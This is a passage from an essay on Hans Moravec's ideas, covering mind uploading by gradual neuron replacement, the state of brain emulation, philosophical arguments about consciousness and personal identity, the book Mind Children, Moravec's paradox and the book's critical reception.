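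Vox finds the Pope's answer insufficient because human beings have always been changing, and it calls for a humanism that can guide people on which changes to accept. It replies to Faggella that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. This gives people a good reason not to volunteer for extinction, although conscious machines could make the same argument for their own survival.

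## Moving a human mind into a machine

Moravec's one other option for people who did not want machines to outclass them was to become machines themselves. He introduced the idea in the Analog manuscript as a possibility for "the egomaniacs among us". In the Endless Frontier essay, he included himself among those who "don't take kindly to being upstaged by our creations". He thought people could keep up with machines only by improving at the speed of technology instead of biological evolution.

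Genetic engineering looked like the obvious way to do that, but Moravec dismissed it as "building robots out of proteins instead of metal and plastic". Proteins are stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and they rule out many methods of construction. These drawbacks are serious in space but much smaller on Earth. The Endless Frontier essay gives another reason that better explains his choice, which is that new genes would help later generations, and someone alive now would find superhuman descendants just as threatening as robots. He also considered moving a human brain into a manufactured body, but that would not make the brain any cleverer.

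### The operation

Moravec described the transfer as a piece of surgery, which he meant as one example of how it might work:

1. A surgeon, probably a robot, opens the patient's skull under local anesthetic. The patient stays awake.
2. The surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface without damaging them, and works out their structure and chemistry.
3. It writes a program that behaves as the clump does, and runs it on a small part of a computer beside the patient.
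4. It connects the computer to the edges of the clump with very fine wires, so that the program receives the same signals as the neurons. Patient and surgeon check that the program responds correctly.
5. It inserts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. A button in the patient's hand makes the relays carry the program's signals instead of the neurons'.
6. The patient presses the button, releases it and presses it again. If nothing seems different, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent and removes the clump.

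The surgeon repeats this until it has replaced the whole brain, occasionally combining several programs into a more efficient one. Finally it disconnects the old body. The computer has a speed control, which was set to "slow" during the operation so that the programs ran at the same speed as the remaining neurons. The patient now turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times as quickly, so a year's thinking takes less than nine hours.

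Moravec also expected people to examine and improve their own programs, which they would need to do to keep up with machines that redesigned themselves. But copying a mind does not require understanding it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an influential study of what people now often call uploading, suggests that engineers need only a complete description of the brain's parts and the rules for how they interact. Engineers could have that description without knowing how the parts produce intelligence. A newly transferred person might therefore be fast and easy to copy but not know how to become smarter.

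The pathologist George Martin proposed mind transfer before Moravec did. In 1971 he suggested in a medical journal that people could have their brains frozen until future computers could read out and run the information in them. Like Moravec, Martin relied on the exponential growth of technology and expected the resulting minds to speed up cultural evolution. In Moravec's version, however, the patient is alive and awake during the transfer and can object at any point.

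### Replacing a hundred neurons at a time

The story is persuasive because each step seems harmless. It relies on three assumptions that Moravec did not defend: that a program with the right inputs and outputs can do everything the clump did, that patients who notice no change have lost nothing, and that a person survives any change made in small enough steps.

The button is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Moravec counts 40 billion neurons in a brain, which makes 400 million clumps of 100. At one second per clump, the operation would take almost 13 years. To finish in a day, the surgeon would have to replace more than 4,600 clumps a second, too fast for the patient to test each one. A test would also reveal little, because someone who lost 100 neurons out of 40 billion would very probably notice nothing, so a button that only disconnected the clump could still pass.

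Comparing the program's signals with the neurons' is a better check, but the two sets will not match exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow until the program and the original diverge. They suggest a more realistic standard, that the program's errors only be smaller than the brain's ordinary noise.

A short test could also miss a failure to learn. Experience changes the connections between neurons, and a program might reproduce a brain's current responses perfectly without reproducing those changes. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a software replica of a fruit fly's brain with this defect, which Eon Systems presented in March 2026. The replica has 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million connections, and it controls a simulated body. The fly walks, turns and grooms its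 antennae, but it cannot form memories. A person transferred in the same way might pass every test in the operating room but be unable to remember the operation afterwards.

### How far brain emulation has come

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as that fly's, and nobody can yet scan a living one as Moravec's surgeon does. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers who want to map every connection must first kill the animal or wait until it dies. They fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice under a microscope. This method is closer to Martin's proposal than to Moravec's.

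Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map, of a tiny worm's brain cells, cost $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are harder to trace. Recording a brain in action is further behind. Even in a worm, no method can follow each signal from more than 90 percent of the neurons at once.

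Moravec usually blamed a shortage of processing power, but that no longer explains this problem well. Large clusters of graphics chips have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, and that the lack of biological data is a more fundamental limit. Nobody knows which details a model needs. Hormones, non-neuronal brain cells and chemicals that adjust how neurons respond may all matter, and Moravec's wires would miss much of this.

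The same report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, but public interest is growing. According to Pinheiro's *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (2026), researchers published a map of a male fly's entire nervous system in September 2026, and within weeks programmers had put versions of a fly's nervous system into the games *Minecraft* and *Doom*. Pinheiro warns that this "is not mind uploading". *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) groups uploading with other long shots such as frozen brains and head transplants. Scientists at Stanford plan to collect data over five years and use it to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

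A model trained on such data could behave like a brain without working like one. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only produces the right outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal processes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the language model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer would either remember the event or report that it could not.

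Moravec's operation begins as an emulation, at least down to the level of 100 neurons. But each time the surgeon combines several programs into a more efficient one, the new program may reproduce their outputs without their inner workings. After enough such changes, the patient could be closer to the diary model than to the original person.

### Would the patient stay conscious?

Moravec assumed that a mind depends on what the parts of a brain do, not on what they are made of, a view philosophers call functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, which transistors might play as well as neurons do.

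Searle attacked this view in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Zenon Pylyshyn replied by imagining an operation like Moravec's, in which chips gradually replace your brain cells and send and receive the same signals. He argued that Searle's position was absurd because it implied that you would go on talking exactly as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it.

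In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) accepted that people might one day build a thinking machine out of chips, but denied that such a machine could think merely because it was running the right program. His objection applies to Moravec's patient, who ends up as a program.

The best-known defense of replacement is the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of him, organized exactly as his brain is, would feel nothing. If chips replaced his neurons one at a time, his consciousness would then have to either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could turn a whole field of experience on and off, which would be unlike anything else in the laws of nature. If it faded, at some stage he would watch a basketball game and praise the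 bright red uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. He would be rational but wrong about almost everything he felt. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon copy would be conscious.

Searle thought that a patient's consciousness could fade as chips replaced neurons, and that the patient might know it. In a passage from 1992 that Chalmers quotes, a patient is going blind and wants to tell the doctors, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that no part of the patient's brain could be producing the horror. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done without the operation, and Searle would hardly want to say that the chips were having the frightened thoughts.

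Chalmers also imagines a switch much like Moravec's button. Suppose he sees red where his silicon copy sees blue. If his brain is replaced in stages, then at some point replacing a tenth of it or less must clearly change the color he sees. Surgeons install a silicon version of that part next to the original, and a switch to choose between them. Each time he flips it, the apple on his desk goes from looking red to looking blue or back, yet he notices nothing, because the rest of his brain works as if he had not touched the switch. Chalmers thinks we should not take this seriously as a possibility.

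If the replacement works properly, the patient will report no change, whatever happens to their experience. Chalmers admits that the experiment would be pointless, because we already know what he would say. Moravec's button can therefore expose a faulty program, but it cannot show that a working one is conscious. We have to rely instead on Chalmers's judgment that a rational person could not be so badly mistaken about their own experience.

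Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disagrees. He argues that if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before, introspection could easily miss a change in experience. This is a good objection, because the surgeon has deliberately kept those signals the same, so we should not trust introspection to detect a change. Chalmers's best answer is that the molecules in our neurons change all the time, so if such changes could alter our experience without our noticing, the colors we experience might be shifting right now.

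Even if Chalmers is right, Moravec's patient might not be conscious. As Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Chalmers's principle leaves open whether only neurons and similar cells can be organized in the necessary way. The principle also applies only to replacements that preserve the brain's detailed organization, and Moravec's surgeon disturbs that organization by combining programs.

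### Copies and backups

A conscious machine with all your memories might still be somebody else. The operation seems to avoid this danger, since there is only ever one patient, with one unbroken train of thought. But Moravec also imagined copying people after the operation, which would remove that protection. He described reading out a person's program, sending it to the Moon by radio and running it on a computer there. The original would be switched off until the traveler's new memories came back. If it stayed on, there would be "two separate versions of you", one with memories of the Moon and one without.

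Two people who exist after the trip cannot both be the person who existed before it, because they would then be the same person as each other. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a machine scans a traveler and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves the original on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone will have your memories, character and intentions because you had them, not that this person will be you. On his view, dying while your replica lives on is about as good as surviving.

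If Parfit is right, the trip to the Moon is harmless, but so is a scan that instantly destroys the brain, and the slow operation was unnecessary. If instead people survive only through gradual replacement, Moravec's patient survives the surgery but dies on the first trip. Moravec was closer to Parfit, since he wrote that "the essence of you is an information packet". On that view, keeping the patient awake and providing the button are mainly for reassurance.

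Small steps do not guarantee survival. Parfit imagined a range of operations, each replacing slightly more of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's than the one before. The person who wakes up from the last operation is not Parfit. Moravec's steps could preserve the patient only if each one kept the patient's memories and character, and the patient would then survive because those were kept, not because the steps were small.

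Backups raise the same problem. Moravec thought that people who copied themselves often enough onto magnetic tape could make personal death "virtually meaningless", because a new machine could run the latest copy after an accident. But if someone had made a copy of you yesterday and started it then, it would now be a separate person, and few people would call your death today meaningless just because that person was still alive. Starting the same copy tomorrow instead seems no better for you. On Parfit's view, though, you would lose only a day's memories, as you might after a blow to the head. Sandberg and Bostrom say that backups would bring "digital immortality" only if people could resolve such concerns about identity.

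In the Endless Frontier essay, Moravec sent the traveler to a neutron star, where a mind made of nuclear matter might think a million times faster. A one-day visit would feel like more than 2,700 years. The original would wake up at home with the memories of those years, and might have very little in common with the person who had set out.

### The community mind

Moravec proposed reuniting versions of a person who had lived apart by merging their memories, with labels to show where each event had happened. Labels might work for events, but they could not settle what the merged person would feel if one version had come back from the Moon in love and the other had stayed behind and grown bitter. Parfit had considered such fusions in 1971, and thought that conflicting desires might cancel out or weaken each other. He did not think fusion had to be as bad as death, though people who were pleased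 with their own character might dislike it.

Moravec expected different people to merge too, sharing selected memories, skills and attitudes. He called this "a very superior form of communication". Nobody could carry all the world's knowledge, so people would have to choose what to keep. Other people's abilities would often be better than their own, so they would nearly always want to make the exchange. The result would be "a gradual erosion of individuality" and an extremely powerful "community mind". In the Endless Frontier essay, he added that you would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences, while your own memories would be "floating around the population at large". If you exchanged 5 percent of your memories every year, only about 8 percent of the originals would be left after 50 years.

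The plan is aimed at egomaniacs who have the operation so that machines will not replace them, but they end up replacing themselves a piece at a time. Every exchange is voluntary and makes them more capable, and anyone who refuses falls behind, under the same competitive pressure that led them to have the operation. Moravec had hinted that the operation might not save them permanently, since he asked only for a way to keep our humanness "at least temporarily until we think of something better".

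The community mind is also evidence against Moravec's assumption about small steps. The exchanges are as gradual as the surgery, yet he accepted that individuality would not survive them. He could reply that the surgery, unlike the exchanges, preserves the contents of a mind. But he also wanted people to modify and improve themselves afterward, and he set no limit on how much they could change before they became someone else.

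He then extended the merger to other species. Dolphins, elephants, whales and perhaps giant squid would join, though a squid's thoughts might be especially difficult to translate because its mind evolved separately from ours. Simpler organisms would contribute only the information in their DNA. Moravec saw this partly as conservation, since the knowledge in genes and minds is now lost when species and individuals die. A human patient holds a button and can stop the operation, but Moravec did not explain how an animal such as a whale would consent.

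The combined mind would spread from the solar system, "converting non-life into mind". If it met others like it, they might fuse, needing only a way to translate between their data. This could continue until the whole universe was one "extended thinking entity". Moravec admitted that it was presumptuous to predict what would happen in such a meeting.

Moravec did not consider how the parts of such a mind would stay in contact. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the faster the parts think, the more isolated they become. To someone thinking at a thousand times our speed, the 1.3 seconds a radio signal takes to reach the Moon would feel like more than 20 minutes, and a message across the galaxy would seem to take 100 million years. A mind that size would be more like a scattered population exchanging letters. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating.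 Most other galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving Earth now to reach them, so minds that began far enough apart could never meet.

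## From the essays to Mind Children

Moravec revised and reused the essays for about twelve years before turning them into a book. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he calls the early versions "an evolving tract" and recalls deciding to redo his estimates more carefully and expand the essay. His work on robots in the early 1980s changed the argument more than the better estimates did.

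### The texts in between

At first Moravec mostly rearranged his existing material. The merged essay of 1977 combined the plan for a machine with many processors and the speculation about the future. In the Endless Frontier essay of 1978, he left out the sorting network, which together with its software had taken up nearly half of the 1976 essay, and wrote more about industry in space.

Moravec's interests shifted after he moved to Carnegie Mellon. His paper "Locomotion, Vision and Intelligence" appeared in the 1984 proceedings of a robotics symposium. He had given his 1974 report the same title, so he had already connected moving, seeing and thinking by then. He developed the connection in *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984), which a newsletter on biomedical computing printed the following June.

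Moravec argued there that "intelligence seems to follow from mobility". A roaming animal keeps meeting new situations, and a wrong response can kill it, for example by taking it over a cliff. Natural selection therefore favors roaming animals that can respond flexibly. A rooted organism can manage with fixed responses, and plants do very well without any sign of intelligence. Clams stay in one place and have tiny nervous systems, while the octopus, also a mollusk, roams and has a large brain.

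Moravec already knew these facts in the 1970s. In his merged essay, he described most mollusks as "intellectually unimpressive sessile shellfish" (sessile animals live fixed in place) and noted the "high mobility" of the octopus and its relatives, but he drew no conclusion from the contrast. Clams and octopuses are good evidence for a link between mobility and intelligence because they are related but live so differently. But slugs also move around, and by Moravec's own count they need only about a thousand neurons, so mobility can't be enough to produce intelligence.

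He thought robots were under the same pressure. A robot arm on an assembly line sees nearly the same thing every time, so it works best with special grippers and a vision program that recognizes a few parts. These are of little use to a robot crossing a cluttered room. Shakey, a mobile robot built at the research institute SRI around 1970, could find its way only among clean walls and a few large, smooth blocks, and even then it took about an hour to find a block and a ramp. The Stanford Cart's program mapped real rooms without recognizing objects. It compared many overlapping views, so a mistake in one of them did little harm.

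Moravec used an errand to illustrate how mobility affects a robot's mind. Someone tells a robot named Uranus to go down the hall to the third door, go in and bring back a cup. The second door has garish posters on it and the light is poor, so the robot fails to count it and tries to go through the fourth door, which leads to a stairwell. A separate program has been checking for drops throughout. As the estimated chance of a drop rises, another program gains priority until it takes control and backs the robot away.

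Someone watching might think the robot was so frightened of the stairs that it forgot about the cup. Moravec thought this description was correct, because a hint of danger can distract an octopus from a meal in the same way, and most people are happy to call that fear. He concluded that octopuses, vertebrates and robots had all evolved emotions because animals and machines that move need to switch quickly between behaviors. The example shows that a robot can need something that works like fear, but it doesn't show whether the robot feels anything.

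The second half of the paper repeats the Endless Frontier essay on succession and mind transfer almost word for word. Moravec toned down a few lines and lowered his figure for the size of killer whale brains from seven times human size to five. He also added other ways to transfer a mind. One used a pocket computer that would watch its owner for a lifetime, learn to imitate them and take over when they died.

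### Culture takes over from genes

The book's prologue introduces another idea that Moravec had only hinted at in the essays. In 1977 he wrote that evolution by DNA and random mutation might give way to a faster evolution of culture and technology. He made this idea the subject of "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway", a 34-page chapter in the 1989 collection *Artificial Life*, and used it to explain why machines would succeed us.

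The argument starts with inheritance. In Moravec's *After Life*, a person begins as about a billion bits of information in DNA, which evolution collected by trial and error over at least three billion years. Evolution then produced animals that store what they learn in the connections between their nerve cells. These connections can change much faster than genes, but what an animal has learned is lost when it dies unless another animal learns it too.

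People have passed on what they learned, first by example and language, then in books and recently in computers. We therefore have two kinds of inheritance, genetic and cultural, and the cultural kind is growing much faster. Moravec notes in *Mind Children* that culture still depends completely on living people to maintain it. He predicts that when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will be able to pass from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job".

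The word "takeover" comes from a theory about the origin of life. M. Mitchell Waldrop opened his *New York Times* review of the book with this theory, and Picciano reproduces the review in *Hans Moravec's Book*. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first things to evolve were crystals of clay. In his account, some crystals came to use organic molecules, which eventually became able to copy themselves and no longer needed the clay. In Moravec's version, our genes are the clay. The comparison makes his idea easy to understand but adds little evidence for it, because nobody has shown that life began this way.

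This explains succession better than the essays do in at least one respect, because it accounts for what the machines would carry on. The essays' argument from competition between societies explains only why people would build more machines. The takeover also gives a clear test of when people become dispensable, which is when machines can do everything needed to keep themselves running, including mining, wiring and repairs as well as design.

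### What went into the book

Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) in October 1988. The publisher's description compared the book to a lecture by Orville Wright on the future of transportation. The book follows the order of the essays for about half its length and then goes well beyond them.

| Part of the book | Main subjects | Relation to the earlier texts |
|---|---|---|
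| Prologue | Culture taking over from genes | Expanded from a few lines |
| 1. Mind in Motion | Mobile robots and their psychology | Mostly from *Robots That Rove* |
| 2. Powering Up | Growth of computing power, the brain, the forecast | Recalculated from the essays |
| 3. Symbiosis | People and computers working closely together | New |
| 4. Grandfather Clause | Mind transfer, merged minds, simulating the past | First two from the Analog essay, the third new |
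| 5. Wildlife | Computer viruses and evolution among programs | New |
| 6. Breakout | Simulated beings that escape into our world | New |
| Appendices | Retina, measuring computation, physical limits | Partly from the essays |

In the first chapter, Moravec added learning to the robot that fetches a cup. The robot repeats actions that produce a "pleasure" signal and avoids those that produce "pain". In biblio-excerptise's extract from *Mind Children*, the robot may find a door closed and knock forever. Moravec compares it to a wasp that drags a caterpillar to her burrow, puts it down and checks the entrance. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar slightly, she brings it back and checks again, apparently for as long as the experimenter keeps moving it. A program that sends a weak pain signal at every repetition would make the robot give up, and the robot would then "have acquired the ability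 to become bored". One reader objected that a robot sent to wake somebody ought to keep knocking, as an alarm clock keeps ringing.

Moravec still measured computing by its unpredictability, which he explained with a children's story. A cat with a hat and a gun is informative because we don't expect it, while a cat with fur and claws is dull. Similarly, a program that adds one to the same number a million times a second does almost no useful work, since anyone can predict the result. However, he now relied on the retina to estimate the brain's computing power.

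He also lowered his estimate of how fast computers improve. In 1984 he had put the gain at a thousandfold per decade, which would close the million-fold gap in twenty years. In the book he counted a trillionfold gain in computing per dollar since about 1900, or roughly a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate the gap would take forty years to close, as he forecast.

The new chapters are further from robotics. Moravec describes "magic glasses" that let people see through the eyes of a distant robot or walk around in an imaginary world. According to LibraryThing's entry for *Mind Children*, he also recounts a 1972 breakdown of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, in which a chance error in one piece of data spread through the whole network. He expected "digital wildlife" to evolve from such accidents and to reproduce sexually, because that produces more variety.

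The original manuscript covered even more. McCarthy read it for the publisher in late 1986, and in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986) he recommended publishing it because it "will stretch many people's imaginations". He liked the skyhooks, orbiting cables Moravec had studied in the 1970s, but thought they had little to do with the rest. He found the projections of computing power "rather dull, though not inaccurate", a milder verdict than he had given in 1976. He also asked Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking, especially about tiny computers, and correct some mistakes about how long certain calculations take.

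In February 1988, eight months before the book came out, Moravec published three pieces under the title "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction" in a science fiction anthology. They covered superdense computers, time travel by computer and "the harmonies of the sphere". The title suggests that the press had made him cut material, although the book still includes computers made of neutron stars and a computer that exploits parallel universes.

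### Moravec's paradox

The best-known idea in *Mind Children* is that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. A page on ragu.meadow.cafe quotes Moravec's usual formulation, that computers can readily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old". People now call this Moravec's paradox, though the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s. The same page quotes the AI researcher Allen Newell, who had already described the idea in 1983 as a myth that grew up in the field.

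Moravec had noticed half of it by the time he revised the Analog essay. He wrote there that the hardest things to automate were the things people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning, and that our nervous systems are "specially wired" for them. This explains why perception takes so much computing, but not why computers did so well at calculus.

In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec argued that animals have been evolving senses and muscle control for about a billion years, and common sense reasoning for perhaps a million, but people have practiced abstract thought for only a few thousand. He called abstract thought "little more than a parlor trick", which a few people learn against their natures, and argued that computers seem good at it because people are bad at it.

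He supported this with a calculation about addition. An average computer in 1984 could add a million large numbers a second, over a million times as fast as a person. But if an engineer rewired one hundred-millionth of a brain's neurons as an adding machine, they could do a thousand sums a second. A whole brain rewired this way could do 100 billion, 100,000 times as many as the computer. The brain has plenty of processing power, but it did not evolve to do arithmetic.

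In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he wrote that computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. His example for arithmetic was William Shanks, who spent years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and got everything after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated over a billion digits.

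In 2026, the paradox still largely holds for skilled manual work. Machines have become even better at mathematics and the other tasks Moravec expected to be easy for them, but people still do nearly all of their own cooking and laundry. Self-driving cars work, but they needed far more practice than a teenager does.

It no longer holds for much of the rest of Moravec's list. In his 1998 preface, he reported that home computers began to recognize printed and spoken words soon after they overtook the mainframes of 1978, as he had predicted. It no longer holds for common sense in conversation either. In 1991 he complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no knowledge of people, diseases or bicycles. He described Cyc, a project to fix this by having people write down a hundred million facts about everyday life. Today's language models have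 learned from ordinary text that bicycles don't get infections.

The order in which machines acquired these abilities fits poorly with Moravec's explanation. If older skills are harder, machines should have mastered language, a recent human invention, long before vision, which is hundreds of millions of years old. But programs could name the objects in photographs about as well as people several years before any could hold a good conversation. The supply of training examples may explain the order better. The web is full of labeled pictures and writing, but it has hardly any records of how hard fingers press when they hold an egg.

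Moravec also favored the wrong approach. He thought mobile robots were the most likely route to common sense and learning, though he expected roboticists' work to converge with that of researchers who worked on reasoning. In 1991 he listed neural nets, along with expert systems and fuzzy logic, among the fads that produce simple demonstrations and then bog down on real problems. Today's leading models are neural nets, and most of them learned to reason without a body. They learned from the writings of people who have bodies, as he could point out, but he had recommended developing these abilities in mobile robots.

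The paradox also matters to culture's takeover from genes. A civilization of machines would have to build its own factories and repair its own power lines, and machines are still weakest at this kind of work. If AI can soon design chips but can't keep a chip factory running without people, people will be indispensable for longer than AI's progress in mathematics would suggest.

### The reviews

Major newspapers and magazines took the book seriously. Carnegie Mellon University's *Book Reviews of Mind Children* lists reviews in the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *New Yorker* within eleven weeks. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), the longest of these that Moravec reprinted in full, calls the book "thought-provoking on every page". The poet and novelist Brad Leithauser was so impressed by the early chapters on how hard it is to make a robot see that he thought even Moravec's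 strangest predictions deserved respect.

Leithauser made two good criticisms. He noticed that Moravec first puts "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for signals in a program, but later drops the marks and writes as if a robot's pain were the same as ours. He also thought that people might make themselves extinct by becoming immortal, because an immortal human being might not be human at all. We can appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh*, he wrote, because we share their authors' helplessness before death.

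Others were hostile. Platt reports in *Superhumanism*, a profile of Moravec, that Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and longtime critic of AI, considered the book dangerous.

The most searching review was by the Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose, in the 1 February 1990 issue of The New York Review of Books. He criticized Moravec for taking it for granted that thinking is computation. Penrose set out three possibilities:

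1. The brain is a kind of computer, and any system that runs the right computation is conscious.
2. A computer could imitate everything a brain does without being conscious, as Searle believed.
3. Conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can imitate.

Penrose thought that if the first was right, we would eventually have to face something like Moravec's future. The second would be the worst case, because unconscious machines could outperform us and take over. He believed the third, which he had defended in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). On that view, computers would always need people to supply understanding and purpose.

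Penrose also objected to particular chapters. Moravec had compared the best robots of the day to spiders. Penrose replied that "equivalence" was a misleading word, because a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does could also do much that a spider can't. This is a strong point, and Moravec's own figures support it, since a machine that is a million times better than a person at one thing and a million times worse at another has no single level of ability.

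Penrose was also right to object to Moravec's idea of a huge computer that would revive the dead by reconstructing everyone who ever lived. He answered that nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough to calculate the past from it. In a passage that Leithauser quotes, Moravec has the computer make random choices and produce many plausible histories instead. That avoids Penrose's objection, but the people in a plausible history would not be the people who had died.

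On 25 January, before the cover date of the issue containing Penrose's review, Alan Lovejoy (1990) was debating the three possibilities in an online group about nanotechnology, in *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec*. Moravec wrote an open letter to Penrose in February. It appeared in print two years later as *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (Moravec, 1992) in *Thinking Robots*, a book for librarians.

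They continued to disagree over mathematics. Penrose's case for the third possibility rests on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that for any consistent program that proves theorems about whole numbers, one can construct a true statement that the program cannot prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so must be doing something the program can't. He later dramatized the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* as a conversation between a man and a robot mathematician. Moravec (1995) opened his review, *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, with that scene.

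The usual reply to Penrose is that the mathematician can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the program never contradicts itself. If human thinking is a program, it is a very complicated one, and we have no way of knowing that it never contradicts itself. Real mathematicians also make mistakes, and the theorem sets no such limit on a program that is allowed to make them. Moravec had another reason to doubt that people would prove irreplaceable in mathematics, since he thought abstract reasoning was among the things we do worst. The mathematical ability of AI models has since favored his view. It does not prove that they understand anything, but Penrose expected computers to lack insight, and mathematics was his best example of insight.

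Penrose complained mainly that readers of the book could not tell the science from the speculation. McCarthy had warned about much the same thing in 1986.

### Where the ideas went next

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec gave dates for the robots he had described in the first chapter. The first machines, in 2000 to 2010, would have the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". Over the next three decades, robots would learn like mammals, then imagine actions before taking them, and finally reason like people. Moravec wrote in the paper's abstract that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor", the phrase Faggella later chose for his interviews.

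Moravec gave each generation ten years, although the corresponding stages of evolution had taken very different lengths of time. In the 1998 preface he estimated that evolution took 300 million years to get from the simplest ancestors to something like a lizard, 150 million more to a mouse, 70 million to a monkey and 50 million to a human. At his usual rate of ten million years of evolution to one year of engineering, the four generations would take 30, 15, 7 and 5 years, and the lizard-like generation would arrive in about 2028. He admitted that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

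*Analog* printed the article in January 1992, almost thirteen years after the essay. The article also appeared in the 1993 proceedings of VISION-21, a NASA conference, alongside Vinge's paper on the technological singularity. Vinge cited *Mind Children* for the steady growth of computing power.

Moravec found another audience among the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, many of them Californian, who hoped to overcome aging and other human limits. He wrote for their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1992 and 1993, and contributed *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1994) to their first conference in 1994. The text repeats parts of *The Universal Robot* word for word.

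Robin Hanson, an economist close to this circle, challenged Moravec's view of computing power in an exchange between the two (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). He asked why anyone should think AI was short of computing power when most researchers in the field thought it was short of knowledge. If they were right, there was no reason to expect AI's abilities to rise with processor speed. Moravec cheerfully conceded that he was better at making up ideas than at fighting for them.

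Easton (1997), in *Moravec's Mind Age*, recalls that as the book columnist of *Analog* he received the manuscript of Moravec's next book and wrote a review, but had to shelve the review when the publisher, Bantam, canceled the project. Oxford University Press published the book as *Robot* in November 1998. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, it updates and expands *Mind Children*. The preview also mentions proposals, which the essays lacked, for letting people live comfortably in a fully automated economy.

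Most later writers know Moravec's arguments from the books rather than the essays. Yudkowsky's imaginary conversation is about *Mind Children*, Joy quotes *Robot*, and Sutton reuses a chart from 1998. But Shulman and Bostrom cite the 1976 essay for the argument from evolution. The general reliance on the books helps explain why people remember Moravec's forecasts for 2010 and later, but rarely the one for 1986.

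The title of the 1988 book has become a phrase in its own right. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, a *Guardian* article (Spinney, 2026), describes a recent dinner in Silicon Valley at which the host told AI researchers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload themselves instead. The host hoped to do without children altogether, whereas Moravec's mind children were machines that would carry on without us.
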